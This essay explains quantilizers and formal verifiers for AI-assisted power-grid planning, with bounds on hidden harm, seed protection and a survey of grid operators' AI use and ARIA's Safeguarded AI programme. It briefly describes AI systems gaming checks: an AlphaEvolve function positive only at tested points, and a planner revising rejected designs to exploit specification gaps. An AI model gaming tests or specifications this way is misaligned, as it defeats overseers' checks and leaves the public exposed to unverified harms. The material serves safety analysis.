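A proof covers every case in the world model, including those nobody would think to test. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview by the British research agency ARIA, David Dalrymple argues that this makes a proof checker much harder to exploit than a set of test cases. One loophole in the AlphaEvolve experiments was a function that was positive only at the tested points, which a proof checker would not accept.

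The proof doesn't cover harms missing from the specification or errors in the world model. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust comes to rest on the specifications and assumptions, and Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for ARIA's research programme of that name, wants people to audit these especially carefully. The draw helps with some of what remains:

| Problem | Verifier | Random draw |
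|---|---|---|
| A design causes blackouts in weather that the model includes | Rejects it | Not needed |
| One design in 10,000 looks cheap because of an input error | May pass it | Picks it at most once in 200 times |
| Nearly all the cheap designs drain a river that the specification omits | Passes them | Nearly always picks one of them |
| The model's interest rate is wrong for every design | Passes them | Has no effect |

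### Redrawing until a design passes

A plain draw from the 10,000 designs would pick any one of them with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The combined procedure picks each of the 200 finalists with a probability of 1 in 200, which is 50 times as high. In general, if a share $p$ of the designs pass and the program draws from the best fraction $q$ of those, then

$$Q(x) \le \frac{\gamma(x)}{pq} \qquad \text{and} \qquad E_Q[h] \le \frac{E_\gamma[h]}{pq}.$$

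With $q = 0.1$, the expected hidden harm was at most 10 times the average under γ. A pass rate of 0.2 raises this bound to 50 times that average.

The program can also draw a design from the cheapest tenth of all the designs, verify only that design, and redraw until one passes. This needs far fewer proofs, and the same formula applies, with $p$ as the share of draws that pass. That share may be lower than before, because leaving out reserves makes a design both cheaper and less safe. If only 2% of the draws pass, the factor is 500. The program then needs 50 draws on average, so the number of rejected draws roughly indicates how far the guarantee has weakened.

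Limiting the number of draws protects the guarantee even if $p$ is unknown. With at most three draws, no design's probability can rise by more than a factor of 30. But if each draw has a 20% chance of passing, all three fail 51% of the time, and the planner then has to fall back on an existing design.

The factor of 50 is the worst case, where all the hidden harm is in designs that pass the verifier. Suppose the specification requires every substation to stand above flood level, and the model leaves out landslides. If only designs with substations on hillsides pass, they carry all the landslide risk. If the hidden harm is unrelated to what the verifier checks, the passing fifth of the designs contains about a fifth of the harm, and the limit is still 10 times the average. The verifier lowers the limit below 10 times the average if the rejected designs contain more than 80% of the hidden harm.

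None of this holds if the AI planner revises a rejected design until it passes, because the revised design no longer comes from γ and the planner may have exploited a gap in the specification.

### The price of a wider draw

Keeping more of the passing designs strengthens the guarantee again. The next table assumes that the modelled costs of the 2,000 passing designs are spread evenly over a range of 5%, and that the model is wrong by 0.1% on average under γ. Costs are relative to the cheapest passing design.

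| Designs in the draw | Limit on hidden harm, as a multiple of the average under γ | Average extra modelled cost | Guaranteed limit on extra real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest only | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000% |
| Cheapest 200 | 50 | 0.25% | 5.25% |
| Cheapest 1,000 | 10 | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| All 2,000 | 5 | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Drawing at random from the 1,000 cheapest designs instead of the 200 cheapest gives a much better guarantee but raises the average modelled cost by 1%, or €1 billion on a €100 billion programme.

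The forecast error determines how much of this €1 billion is a real loss. If the errors are normally distributed noise, the expected loss is €10 million when 1% of the variation in modelled cost is real and €500 million when half of it is. Errors common to all the designs do not reduce the loss.

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) recommends 43 network projects for the 2030s in *The future for Great Britain’s electricity infrastructure for the 2030’s and beyond*. *UK power grid needs £89bn investment, NESO reports*, a web page by the energy supplier Fuse Energy, puts the necessary investment at £89 billion, so a real loss of 1% would be £890 million. That equals about 30 years of NESO's savings from more accurate solar forecasts, which reduce its reserve costs by £30 million a year, according to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026). An authority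 should therefore have good evidence that the cost ranking is mostly noise, or that a badly flawed design could top it, before it accepts such a loss.

### Plans made in stages

The guarantee also weakens when a planner makes several separate draws. With $q$ = 0.1, each draw can make a choice ten times as likely as under γ, so three independent draws can make a combination of choices 1,000 times as likely.

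Suppose three neighbouring regions each plan their own power supply. In each region, a tenth of the designs under γ rely on imports during cold, windless weeks, and these are the cheapest because they need fewer backup plants. Each region's model assumes that the neighbours will have spare power. If each region drew independently from γ, all three would rely on imports one time in 1,000. If each drew from its own cheapest tenth, all three would rely on imports every time, and none would have power to export. A single draw from the cheapest tenth of combined plans for the three regions would have this result only one time in 100.

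Taylor gives an example with two games, in each of which the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform, and $q$ is one eighth. A quantilizer that plays the games separately always names two numbers above 0.875. Only one in 64 pairs has both numbers that high, so if all the harm lies in those pairs, the expected harm is 64 times the average under γ. A quantilizer that treats the games as one decision draws from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5, and the factor is only 8. Treating the games as one decision also lowers the average total score from 1.875 to 1.67.

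If the total harm is the sum of the harm in each game, separate draws also stay within a factor of 8. Taylor warns that this assumption can be dangerous, because the harm can lie in the pattern of many choices. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, while another computer happens to record each choice as a one or a zero and runs the record as software after a million choices. Each choice has a probability of one half under γ, so no single trade looks unusual, but the whole sequence could be the code of a dangerous AI. Independent random draws would practically never produce that sequence. Taylor suspects that independent draws are usually safe, but leaves open what condition would allow them and still rule out such patterns.

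For infrastructure, the safest approach is to draw a whole programme at once. If the planner drew separately for each of NESO's 43 projects, each time from the better half of the options, the combined factor could reach about 9 trillion. To keep it at 10, each draw would have to include the best 95% of the options, excluding only the worst 5%. When later decisions depend on future prices or demand, the planner can draw a complete plan that includes instructions for each case.

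### Control of the list and the seed

A draw is impartial only among the designs on the list, so whoever influences the list also influences the result. A company that submits one proposal in ten slightly different versions has ten chances to win. Someone who decides how to divide the variables has similar influence, as in the earlier example of the split wind region. An official could also add a requirement that only one design meets, which would decide the result before the draw. An AI planner that writes the proposals has as much influence as the company with ten versions, even if nobody intended it.

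The random seed also needs protection, because an official could secretly try different seeds until one selects a favourite design. With 100 finalists, ten tries have about a 10% chance of success and 100 tries about a 63% chance, and a computer can try thousands in a moment.

Announcing the seed in advance prevents this, but it could let people manipulate the draw if the list is still open. If an authority announced that it would use seed 123, PyPSA-Eur's default, anyone with the software could work out which place on the list would win and try to get their own design into it.

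The authority should therefore fix everything else before the seed is known. It could publish the final list in order, together with the model, the specification, $q$ and the program that makes the draw. It would then take the seed from an event that nobody can predict, such as the national lottery numbers on a date announced beforehand. Anyone could repeat the calculation afterwards.

Alternatively, the interested parties could produce the seed together. Each submits a sealed number from 0 to 99, and the last two digits of the sum determine which of the 100 designs is chosen. The result is fair as long as at least one party picks its number at random, even if all the others collude. The rules must also cover the case where a party sees the other numbers and then refuses to reveal its own.

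An auditor can test the selection program by running it with many seeds. The limit on each design's probability also applies to any feature that designs share. If 1% of the designs under γ include a certain type of storage and the allowed factor is 10, at most 10% of the runs should select a design with it. A rate of 30% in 1,000 runs would show that the program is faulty or that the designs do not come from γ.

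### Justifying a project chosen at random

Planning authorities usually have to give reasons for their decisions, and people who will live beside a new power line may not accept a random draw as a reason. The authority would have to justify the list of designs in the draw by showing that every design meets the specification and that the model isn't accurate enough to rank them reliably by cost. Residents need a chance to object before the draw, while the authority can still remove a design. If one route crosses a wetland and another does not, the specification or the cost should account for that difference before the draw.

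An exact optimizer's choice can also be hard to defend. If it chose a design for being €3 million cheaper out of €100 billion, a different solver setting might have reversed the order. Still, people can examine that reason and show that it is wrong, while the result of a fair draw gives them no reason to examine.

The authority also has to accept the result of the draw. If it redraws whenever protests are strong enough, the protests act as a second verifier. When only one design in five avoids a redraw, the limit on hidden harm becomes five times weaker. Redrawing also makes the final choice more likely to fall on places where people are less able to organize.

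Ammann raises similar questions about specifications, because they include choices about acceptable risk that affect people who had no part in writing them. Ammann's programme funds research into how affected groups could deliberate over these choices and what institutions would let people contest the results. A public draw would need similar deliberation, and similar ways to contest the results, for its list and its value of $q$.

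### How grid planners use AI

No published reports describe a grid operator using an AI planner with a verifier and a random draw. In 2025 and 2026, operators mostly used AI and related automation for forecasting and to speed up studies of new power plants. An operator must do such a study before a plant can connect to the grid, to find out whether the existing lines can carry its power and what upgrades are needed.

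The Midwestern grid operator MISO uses SUGAR, a program developed by the company Pearl Street. David Rosner, a member of the US energy regulator FERC, wrote to six grid operators that SUGAR had repeated one of these studies in 10 days, with largely similar results. The original took almost two years. In MISO's tests, SUGAR matched more than 99% of the grid constraints that the existing software had identified, according to slides published by ESIG, an energy research group. In answers also published by ESIG (2025), Pearl Street says that SUGAR is meant to replicate MISO's study process and does not consider uncertainties outside it. The close match is therefore evidence that SUGAR does the same job faster, but the match can't reveal errors that both programs share.

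PJM, the large market in the eastern United States, received 811 applications in its latest round. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) describes how HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry, helps review the application data. PJM is still evaluating the tool's effect. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission also funds AI tools for connection studies and grid operation, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

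Lucy Yu, the British government's AI Champion for clean energy, surveyed companies and network operators. Her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026) reports that they already use AI in planning and operation, but that its use remains "partial rather than systemic". One obstacle is uncertainty about how to test and monitor AI systems where reliability is essential. Yu also wants planning to rely more on probabilities and less on fixed rules, but notes that this approach is not yet mature anywhere. Her full review, published in September 2026, recommends moving to risk-based planning and setting clear rules for more autonomous systems.

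Poor records are another obstacle. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Such a utility also could not show that its designs came from γ, so it would need better records before it could use a quantilizer.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The most direct attempt to build a planner with a verifier is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and should end in late 2027. The original plan was to build an AI system that produces proofs along with its decisions and to test it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

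ARIA has since changed the plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part because Dalrymple expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the necessary capabilities soon. It later dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann is now the director, and Dalrymple is an adviser. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists rolling funding for cybersecurity as open.

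The programme's work on formal models could still be useful for planning. Ammann wants a common language for world models that can handle uncertainty both with and without known probabilities. A specification could, for instance, limit how much an action raises the probability of a harmful outcome compared with taking no action. Ammann lists transmission planning as a possible use and describes planning tools whose recommendations come with checkable guarantees "relative to a formal model". Such a guarantee would not determine which of the passing plans to choose.

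ARIA is letting its existing application projects run to their scheduled end. One of them, SAGEflex at the University of Oxford, is about operating a grid rather than deciding what to build. It uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs learn by trial and error to coordinate, to manage flexible electricity use and supply at the edge of the grid. According to Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex*, grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. The researchers are developing a series of test problems for it and hope that safeguards will give operators enough confidence to use it (University of Oxford, 2025).
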